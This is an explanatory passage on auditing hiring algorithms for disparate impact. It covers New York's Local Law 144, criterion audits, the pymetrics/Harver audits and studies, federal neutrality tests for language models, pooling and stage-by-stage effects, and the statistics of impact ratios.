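An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided the summary justifies the exclusion and gives the group's size and rate. Because the limit is a percentage, it does not reliably keep very small groups out of the ratios. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the auditor has to include a group of only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants.

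Audits must normally use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. Several employers can pool their data, but an employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. Audits may use test data, meaning any other data, only when there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit".

That phrase fails the test of reliability. Statistical significance is a property of a result, such as a gap between two groups, and it is unclear what it would mean for a whole audit. DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance or for the quality of test data, so each auditor decides. DCWP's position on inferred data is also unclear. Its published answers forbid auditors to use software that guesses applicants' race or sex, but Lam and colleagues report that city officials indicated, in a public question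 session and afterwards, that such guesses might be acceptable in test data. An auditor who knew only the published answers would therefore apply a different rule from one who also knew what the officials had said.

The independence conditions are more definite. Anyone who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool cannot audit it. Auditors also can't work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

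Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, or link to it there. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

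None of these provisions sets a pass mark. In DCWP's example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and the rule attaches no consequence to it. DCWP confirms that Local Law 144 requires no particular action after a bad result, although discrimination law may. An employer therefore complies by having a recent audit and publishing the summary, whatever the ratios are. The law specifies what auditors must calculate, but anyone who wants to judge the results needs criteria from another source.

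### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues propose such criteria as part of what they call a *criterion audit*, in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of conditions derived from a law or standard. For the supermarket chain's screener, it would go like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the screener does, who uses it and whether anyone has tested it for bias.
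2. **Submission of documents.** The vendor sends evidence for each criterion, including its own calculation of the impact ratios. The auditor asks for more where necessary and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading message logs or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation.
4. **Report.** The auditor publishes a finding on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may first point out factual errors.
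5. **Certificate.** The auditor issues a certificate showing whether the screener passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 audit criteria for Local Law 144, each with more detailed requirements. Eight concern the impact analysis. The company must define the tool, the data, the demographic categories, the favourable outcome and the metric, then identify which groups do better and worse, disclose the impact ratios and calculate statistical significance. It must also justify its choice of data and list every setting customers can change that affects who is selected. A company with an impact ratio below 0.8 can still pass the audit, but it must justify why the group is at a disadvantage.

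Three more criteria concern governance. A person or committee at the company must be accountable for the risk of disparate impact, have defined duties, and have carried them out before the audit began. They must also have real influence over changes to the product. The last three criteria require a recent risk assessment that identifies the relevant risks of bias and evaluates them properly.

Local Law 144 does not require governance or risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added them because they doubt that anyone can judge an impact analysis without knowing how the company produced it. In their example, a company's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor checking the impact ratios then needs to ask whether the company's definition of "selected" accounts for this, because the ratios could easily be calculated correctly and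 still not reveal the problem.

The criteria vary in how consistently auditors could apply them. One specifies a binomial z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones, so two competent auditors would choose the same test. Another asks for risks to be assessed "in a sufficiently rigorous manner", which depends on the auditor's judgement. Lam and colleagues accept that auditors need training for such decisions and mostly learn on the job. They also warn that little prevents an auditor from making its audits easy to pass, so companies can shop around for a favourable opinion.

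### Testing the system or checking the company's tests

In the procedure above, which Lam and colleagues call *indirect verification*, the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the work. In a *direct assessment*, the auditor does the testing. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it is more efficient, since some companies have hundreds of algorithms, and partly because auditors who run the tests would be judging their own work. They acknowledge that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

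The argument about auditors judging their own work is stronger for some tests than for others. Designing a set of artificial résumés takes many decisions, so a second reviewer would help. An impact ratio takes only three divisions, and an auditor with the chain's full records could recalculate it in minutes. The auditor would also notice if the vendor had dropped the applications from March, which might not be apparent from the vendor's documents. DCWP's examples also point towards direct assessment, because the employer or vendor in them gives historical data to an independent auditor, who conducts the audit. It is at least debatable whether checking a company's own calculations fits that wording.

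### Reading a published audit report

BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work, used this method in a report dated 17 July 2025 on Harver's Soft Skills Platform, also known as pymetrics. Applicants play games that measure behavioural traits, and the platform gives recruiters a recommendation on whether to consider them. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* contains the vendor's summary, followed by the full report.

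The first sentence of BABL AI's letter limits the audit to Harver's "bias testing assertions and related documentary evidence", which means Harver's claims about its own tests. According to the findings, Harver did the testing, most recently in June 2025 on data from 2024. BABL AI also declined to determine whether Local Law 144 covers the platform, and audited it as if the law applied.

According to the list of procedures that follows, the auditors inspected documents and samples of the testing data, interviewed employees and watched selected parts of the analysis. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes no test of the platform by the auditors themselves.

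BABL AI's opinion is that Harver's bias testing and results are, "in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". It gives this opinion with *reasonable assurance*, which it describes as a high level of assurance but no guarantee that an audit will detect every material misstatement. For *limited assurance*, the lower level, an auditor does less work, often mainly asking questions and looking for odd-looking figures, and concludes only that it found nothing to suggest that the claims were wrong. For the supermarket chain, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask the vendor how it counted applicants. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also trace a sample of applicants from the original records to the final table.

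A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the claims. Whether an error meets this test depends on the case. Harver's figures cover 119,242 women, so errors in the results of 100 of them would change the women's impact ratio by less than 0.002. At the supermarket chain, where the women's ratio was exactly 0.8, an error about one woman could move it across the four-fifths line. Materiality in this sense concerns errors in the company's claims, not the size of the gap between groups, so a company that correctly reports an impact ratio of 0.33 has made no misstatement.

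BABL AI gives Harver a pass overall and on impact, governance and risk assessment. The published ratios are all above 0.9, including 0.992 for women and 0.914 for Asian applicants. An applicant counts as "selected" if they score above the 50th percentile, the default threshold for a "Recommend" rating. Customers can change the thresholds, so the figures might not hold for an employer who set a higher one or interviewed only people rated "Highly Recommend".

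The ratios also leave out many people. Of 474,711 applicants, 331,177 were missing a record of their sex, race or both, so the ratios for combined groups cover only about 30 per cent of the total. The 2 per cent exclusion removes more, including 2,440 people of two or more races from the ratios by ethnicity. Among the combined groups, Native American or Alaska Native women had the highest selection rate, 0.645, but there were only 138 of them. If the table had included every group and used these women as the benchmark, men of two or more races, with a rate of 0.506, would have had a ratio of 0.78. The exclusion is defensible, because a rate based on 138 people may owe a good deal to chance, but it determines whether any ratio falls below 0.8.

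Some of the evidence stays private. BABL AI passes Harver on the criterion that requires an analysis of uncertainty and tests of statistical significance, but the results tables show neither. According to a note, the information printed under each criterion is not the documentary evidence itself.

BABL AI states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free" and covered no protected characteristics beyond race, ethnicity and gender, so it provides no evidence about age or disability. The vendor is much less careful in its summary. It tells employers that the audit shows the tools to be "fair and unbiased", which BABL AI did not conclude. It also describes impact ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 as above the "legal threshold", though Local Law 144 has no such threshold. BABL AI's own appendix describes the last stage of the process as certifying the client's algorithm, even though the opinion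 covers only the client's testing.

### A hard case: ideological neutrality

Unlike Local Law 144, the US government's requirement that the language models it buys be ideologically neutral does not tell auditors what to count. The requirement comes from an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which also requires models to be "truth-seeking". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, told agencies to put both principles into their contracts. The neutrality requirement is a good test of how far an auditor can turn a principle into criteria, although checking for political slant is not a bias audit in the usual sense.

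The order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vought requires agencies to request a use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guidance and a way for users to complain. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memorandum contains no metric or threshold for deciding what counts as a violation, although a vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract.

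Intention is hard to audit. An auditor could read the developer's standing instructions to the model, and an order to praise one party would be clear evidence of intention. But finding no such order would prove little, because developers also shape a model through their choices of training data. The exception for judgements that users can see is a more promising basis for a criterion. Two auditors with access to the instructions could apply the criterion "The vendor publishes every standing instruction about political subjects" in much the same way.

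The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that focuses more on behaviour. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for this, using prompt pairs where feasible, and verify compliance again every year. But the clause sets no numerical threshold for "systematically", and its phrase "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" makes it unclear who writes the tests.

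A stricter criterion could be that, over 500 published prompt pairs, each requesting the same task about a Democratic and a Republican politician, refusal rates differ by no more than two percentage points. If the criterion also fixed the model version, the settings and the definition of a refusal, different auditors should get similar results. However, a model could pass while writing a warm tribute to one politician and a grudging one to the other. To catch that, the auditor would need people or another model to rate the tone, and those raters may have political leanings too.

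Policy questions are even harder to test. "Argue for higher taxes" and "argue for lower taxes" make a reasonable pair. "Explain why vaccines cause autism" and "explain why vaccines do not cause autism" are equally symmetrical, but a truthful model should treat them differently. The test writer must first decide which disputes have a factual answer, and people with different politics often disagree about that.

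According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example in an earlier draft of a contract clause that banned favouring "ideological dogmas". In June 2026 it removed the example but kept the ban. The earlier wording gave auditors something definite to look for, but only on one side of politics, so it lacked neutrality in the ISAE 3000 sense. The revised wording is more neutral but less reliable, because auditors have to decide what counts as a dogma.

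An agency could settle these questions by publishing the prompts, the scoring method and a pass mark. Auditors could then agree on whether a model had passed, even if they still disagreed about whether it was neutral.

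## Whether the data match the decision being judged

Once the criteria are in place, the auditor needs evidence about the decisions those criteria cover. A vendor can supply accurate records of millions of decisions that reveal little about the one in dispute, because the records come from other jobs, another step in the hiring process, an older release of the software or different applicants. Four questions help an auditor check the match, here for the supermarket chain's résumé screener:

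- Which decisions do the data cover? The vendor may offer one ratio for all its customers, when the chain wants to know about its store managers.
- Which stage do they cover? The screener's scores may be even, but a recruiter might still choose unevenly among the people who pass.
- Which version of the tool produced them? If the vendor retrained the screener in June, applications from the spring describe software that the chain no longer uses.
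- Which population do they describe? The vendor may have tested the screener on office workers in another country.

### Which decisions to count together

The set of decisions over which an auditor computes rates is the *unit of analysis*. It can be one job, one employer or all of a vendor's customers, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the chain also screens warehouse workers and accountants, and each job attracts 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

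| | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Accounting | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has an impact ratio well below four-fifths, yet the pooled rates are identical. The pooled figure is correct, and it is the right one for judging whether the chain advances fewer Black applicants overall, but a Black applicant for an accounting job gains nothing from the success of Black applicants at the warehouse.

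Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the screener advances 60 per cent of both groups for the warehouse job and 20 per cent of both for the accounting job. If 160 of the 200 white applicants apply for the warehouse job, 160 of the 200 Black applicants apply for the accounting job, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, 52 per cent of the white applicants advance and only 28 per cent of the Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the screener treats the groups alike in both jobs, because the pooled rates also depend on which jobs people applied for.

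### The pymetrics case

Three studies of pymetrics, a game-based assessment now owned by Harver, show how much the choice of data matters. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role play its games from how other people in its database play them. The model then recommends applicants who play like the employees. The tool therefore consists of hundreds of models, each of which could treat groups differently.

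pymetrics' own researchers looked at 60 models that the company built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020, covering roughly 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. These are reassuring averages, but the standard deviation of the Black–white ratio was 0.10. A model one and a half standard deviations below the average would have had a ratio of 0.78. The published averages, for all the models together and for families of jobs, did not reveal whether any individual job fell that low.

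In the second study, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues carried out an outside audit of pymetrics in the summer of 2020, with pymetrics' cooperation. They tested the company's claim that before deploying any model, it checked that the impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both of its usual cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. They read the code from seven completed client projects, one of which came with its data, and confirmed that the standard code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models did not take race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the employee data, as a dishonest client might, but failed.

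The auditors also examined human error. A data scientist at pymetrics could in principle upload a model without testing it, but had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist reviewed the work. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection. They also found that the pattern of missing game results differed between groups, but the method pymetrics used to fill the gaps had little effect on the ratios. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits of the audit's scope.

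pymetrics ran its check on a *bias group*, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, selected so that each demographic group was equally represented. These people had applied for other jobs, and Wilson and colleagues warned that they could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled the applicants for a particular job. pymetrics gave them some evidence that the group was diverse. The players came from 191 countries, about 40 per cent of them from the United States, and the company's models covered 16 of the 23 major occupational groups in a standard US classification. But a diverse group can still differ greatly from the people who apply to one bank in London.

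pymetrics said that it also retested models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues thought this a reasonable safeguard, but the audit did not cover it. Nor did it cover models with customised training or testing, combinations of race and sex, or whether the games predict performance at work. The audit is good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it described, and much weaker evidence about what happened to people who applied for jobs.

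Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the missing data for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does when it reports its own results. They then calculated impact ratios for all the applications together and for each position separately. A position counted as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They repeated the count with a correction for the false positives that hundreds of tests will produce.

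| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | With adverse impact | With adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 |

The pooled ratios agree with the company's earlier finding, but the results for individual positions are quite different. Before correction, 17.6 per cent of the positions analysed showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 8.5 per cent against Asian applicants. After correction, the figures were 10.6 and 5.3 per cent. The corrected figures are the safer guide to how common the problem was, though Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much to an enforcement agency deciding which employer to investigate.

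By the corrected counts, 25.9 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's own group. The shares of applicants are higher, at 30.7 and 18.5 per cent, because someone who applied to several positions is counted if any one of them was affected. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, gives the application figures, rounded to 26 and 15 per cent, as shares of applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

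Grouping similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical occupations, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which would pass the four-fifths rule, yet 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction and 8 after it. When the researchers looked at sex alone, they found adverse impact against women in only 17 positions and against men in one. When they combined race and sex, however, they found that 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

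Models that had passed a test before deployment did worse with real applicants. This may be because the applicants for a given job differed from the bias group, or because of the customised models that some clients had. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and Wilson and colleagues did not examine the yearly retests that should have caught the failures.

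The 2026 study has limits of its own:

- It measures recommendations, not hires. The researchers believe that employers were very likely to reject anyone whom pymetrics did not recommend, but they could not observe this. Some clients also sorted applicants into more than two tiers.
- It uses a US rule as a yardstick for a worldwide pool of applicants. Most gave no country, only 16 per cent reported living in the United States, and the most common city was London.
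- It has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so it cannot show whether the models were valid or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.
- About 62 per cent of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups. The researchers expect that this led them to undercount the problem.
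- It covers one vendor, whose games may behave differently from résumé screening, and stops at the end of 2022.

Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Fortune (2026). The impact ratios above 0.9 in Harver's 2025 audit report come from newer data, but they are a single set for the whole platform, so they can't show whether individual positions still have the problem.

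### Measuring each position

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. The US guidelines behind the four-fifths rule already apply it job by job, and were written with a single employer in mind. Combining the results of a vendor that screens for 156 employers treats all their hiring as one process. The researchers note that New York's official guidance does not address the difference between measuring each position and combining results, and that its worked example appears to merge data from several employers.

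One objection to publishing a ratio for every vacancy is that vacancies with few applicants give noisy ratios. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and each has a 50 per cent chance of advancing. The lower rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 56 per cent of the time, purely by chance. An auditor who published these ratios would make many fair employers look biased and let unfair ones blame their low ratios on chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would almost never produce a ratio that low.

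This is a reason to be careful about jobs with few applicants, but not to pool all jobs together. Positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, so many were large enough to analyse separately. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and required statistical significance for the rest. With these exclusions, unfairness in a small position could go undetected. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions entered the analysis for Black applicants.

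For small jobs, an auditor can combine similar vacancies without pooling everything the vendor screens. If the supermarket chain hires one manager at each of 80 stores, using the same screener, cutoff and job description, the auditor can reasonably count the 80 vacancies as one job. There is much less reason to add accountants just because the same vendor screens them. An auditor could also combine positions that share a model, as many of the pymetrics positions did (there were 555 models for 1,746 positions). But the applicants might differ from one position to another, and opposite gaps could cancel, as they did in the warehouse example. Where the choice is debatable, the auditor should report the results both ways and state which decisions each figure covers.

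Some harms show up only when an audit counts results by person rather than by position. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so different employers may judge the applicant on the same results. Some employers also used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent.

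That rough comparison could be misleading if people who applied to four positions chose unusually selective ones. The researchers therefore used each position's actual rejection rate as their baseline, and still found more people rejected everywhere than expected by chance. They ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and those results were close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States and measured callbacks.

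The researchers also simulated 939 of the applicants applying much more widely, and all of them received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models tested. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their own by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio for each position would not detect this pattern, which can occur even when every group has the same selection rate.

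### Following applicants from stage to stage

Small gaps can compound over a hiring process. Suppose women pass the supermarket's screener, a recruiter's review and an interview at 90 per cent of the men's rate each time. Each stage has an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above four-fifths, but women get through all three at 73 per cent of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A later stage can also offset an earlier one, so that the final figures look equal even though many women lost their chance at the start.

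Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed candidates through such a process in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit by Eticas.ai of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The data contain about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
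3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words.
4. TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, searches the agency's candidates.
5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes the final choice.

Overall, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have had little to report.

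The shortlists tell a different story:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 (women had the higher rate) |

Men and women did about equally well in jobs paying less than €15,000, so the gap was largest in better-paid or more secure jobs. It also varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already the majority of matched candidates, their share rose at shortlisting.

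Some of the difference arose before shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women were matched to lower-paying vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors. An auditor who looked only at the shortlists would have missed this, because shortlisting rates are calculated from vacancies that have already been matched.

The stages show where the gaps appeared, but not what caused them. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search words, their reasons for leaving people off a shortlist, or the candidates the platform did not return. It also had no access to the platform's matching method. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

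The data do not include skills or work experience, so differences in either could also explain the result, and 24 per cent of records do not state gender. Candidates with more education were about 40 per cent less likely to reach a shortlist than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women were overrepresented in several of the more educated groups, so a preference against overqualified candidates could explain part of their disadvantage. The ratio of 0.79 is also too close to the threshold to be strong evidence on its own. The similar pattern across salaries, hours and sectors is more persuasive, though these comparisons use the same vacancies and so are not independent tests.

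The audit also found nobody aged 55 or over in the data at any stage, although this group made up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force, so no selection rate existed for them. They may never have registered, employers' requirements or analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Ratios cover only the people in the records, so the auditor had to compare the candidate pool with official labour statistics to notice that anyone was missing.

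### Parts that pass separately

In Barcelona, one agency managed most of the process, but many employers combine software from several companies, and each company may test only its own part. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that these separate tests can miss bias that arises from the combination. Their example combines a parser that extracts facts from résumés, a ranking algorithm that scores them, and a cutoff chosen by the employer.

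Suppose 100 men and 100 women send résumés to the supermarket chain, and the parser is meant to extract 20 facts from each résumé. When a résumé shows a career break, the parser fails to record the most recent job, which affects 24 women and 2 men. It still gets 98.8 per cent of the facts right for women and 99.9 per cent for men, so it passes a test that requires 98 per cent for both.

The ranking algorithm comes from another vendor, which tests it on résumés that staff have typed in correctly. In that test, 50 men and 50 women score 60 or more, so the algorithm passes too, and so does the chain's cutoff of 60. But the algorithm gives the most recent job a lot of weight, and any résumé missing that job scores below 60. If half of the people with misread résumés would otherwise have scored 60 or more, the chain loses 12 qualifying women and 1 man. It interviews 38 women and 49 men, an impact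 ratio of 0.78.

Each test was accurate, but none used the data that the system's parts receive in actual use. The ranking algorithm's test used only perfectly transcribed résumés, a population that the algorithm never receives at the chain. The parser's test counted every fact equally, although the next part of the system gives some facts more weight than others.

The vendors may also design for different standards. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a parser designed to ignore group membership, a ranking algorithm designed to equalise selection rates, and an employer's cutoff designed to meet the four-fifths rule. Each company can truthfully report that it met its own standard, even though the combined system meets none of the three.

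An auditor who finds the gap then has to work out who should fix it. The parser's vendor could handle career breaks better, the other vendor could reduce the weight on the latest job, or the chain could have a person check incomplete records. Any of these might work, but the chain cannot change the vendors' software, and the vendors may not know how the chain uses it. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that often no single company can see the entire process, even if all of them cooperate. That seems too strong in general, because an auditor with permission from every company could send the same résumés through the complete system and record what each part does to them, but it is fair when the companies protect their methods as trade secrets.

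Their paper reviews research and regulation. It explains how parts that each pass a test can still discriminate when combined, but does not measure how often this happens. Still, it gives good reason to prefer results from the complete system, run with the employer's own settings, over a collection of suppliers' test reports. Tests of the separate parts remain useful for finding the cause of a gap.

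### When the tool or the applicants change

A complete system can also change after the audit. Vendors retrain ranking algorithms and update parsers, and employers move cutoffs. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that laws requiring yearly audits leave unclear which of these changes require a new audit. Wilson and colleagues state that their audit supports no claims about pymetrics before the summer of 2020 or about products it modified afterwards.

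How much a change matters depends on what it affects. A new colour scheme for the recruiter's screen will probably leave the old impact ratios relevant. If the supermarket chain raises its cutoff from 60 to 80, the old ratios are almost useless as evidence about the new decisions, even though the software is the same, but the auditor could recalculate them from the stored scores. If the model is retrained, the stored scores will be out of date too, and the auditor will have to run the old applications through the new model or wait for new ones.

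Results can shift even if nobody changes the software. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a wave of layoffs that changes who applies for technology jobs. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. If the ratio between the groups' rates had stayed the same, that fall alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the narrowing must have come from something else, such as different candidates, vacancies or habits among the analysts, but Galdón-Clavell could not determine what. An auditor who pooled all five years would have reported a gap too small for 2017 and too large for 2022.

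Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring between audits. Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest auditing at least every quarter, and again after major changes to the software, the cutoff or the applicant pool. Quarterly audits would be expensive for a small employer and would leave fewer decisions in each sample. Sharma and Molamohammadi also suggest logging the software version, settings and cutoff behind every decision, which is cheaper. Without that log, an auditor with a full year of applications may be unable to tell which ones went through the tool the employer uses now.

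## Sample size, chance and missing demographic data

Records can cover the right decisions and still not support a finding, because there may be so few applicants that chance could have produced the gap between groups, or the auditor may not know the race or sex of many of them. Collecting more applications reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't help with missing demographic data if the new applicants also leave the questions about race and sex blank.

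Chance matters even when the auditor has every application, because people want to know how the screener treats applicants in general, including next year's. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women got interviews at the supermarket chain last year, the impact ratio for that year was 0.8, and no test is needed to establish that. But last year's applicants are a sample of applicants in general, and a few different people could have changed the result.

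### Testing for chance

The usual tool is the two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues used on the pymetrics data. It starts by assuming that the tool selects both groups at the same underlying rate, then measures how surprising the observed gap would be. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, the steps are:

- Calculate the rate for both groups together: p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂).
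- Calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance: SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).
- Divide the observed gap by it: **z = (s₁ − s₂) / SE**.

If the underlying rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time, so auditors usually call a result outside that range statistically significant. At the supermarket chain, p is 0.45, the standard error is 0.070 and z is 1.4. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16 per cent of the time, a probability called the *p-value*.

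A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives a range of values for the impact ratio that fit the data. Statisticians usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

**SE of ln(ratio) = √((1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂))**

The 95 per cent interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor. For the chain, the SE is 0.158 and the factor is 1.36, so the interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09. The data are consistent with a screener that badly disadvantages women or one that slightly favours them.

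The four-fifths rule and the significance test can disagree in both directions:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Adverse impact | 0.9, not significant | 0.19 to 1.86 |
| 50 of 100 and 40 of 100 | 0.80 | None, just | 1.4, not significant | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | None | 7.1, significant | 0.87 to 0.93 |

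With ten people in each group, the ratio looks very bad but is little evidence of a real gap. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.36, but it is only approximate for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which counts every way of distributing eight interviews among the 20 applicants, gives 0.65. With 10,000 people in each group, the gap is almost certainly real, but it is smaller than the gaps the four-fifths rule is meant to catch. The ratio measures the size of a gap, while z also depends on the number of people, so readers of an audit need both.

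*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping fixed thresholds and treating any statistically significant difference in selection rates as a violation. This stops auditors from treating a group of 10 like a group of 10,000, but with enough applicants, a difference of half a percentage point would count as a violation. The paper also describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 20 percentage points on the difference between selection rates, when the rule limits their ratio.

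An auditor can keep the threshold and still allow for chance by writing the interval into the criterion. The tool passes if the whole interval lies above 0.8 and fails if the whole interval lies below it; otherwise the result is inconclusive. The largest case in the table passes, and the other two are inconclusive. A company whose groups both had a rate of 50 per cent would need about 155 people in each group to pass, or about 616 if the rates were 50 and 45 per cent. This criterion puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas one that fails only tools with a statistically significant gap benefits companies with little data.

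The interval formula assumes that the auditor chose the two groups beforehand, but the impact ratio uses whichever group has the highest rate, and that is partly due to chance. If a fair tool selected people from five groups of 50 at the same underlying rate of 50 per cent, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 0.7 of the highest. Even a fair tool can therefore be expected to produce low ratios when there are many small groups.

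### Power

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. The two examples below both have a true impact ratio of 0.8:

| Applicants in each group | Power when true rates are 50% and 40% | Power when true rates are 10% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 7% |
| 400 | 81% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 35% |
| 3,200 | Over 99% | 80% |

An audit with 100 people in each group would therefore usually fail to detect a ratio of 0.8, even at the higher rates. Selective employers need far more data, because few people succeed in either group.

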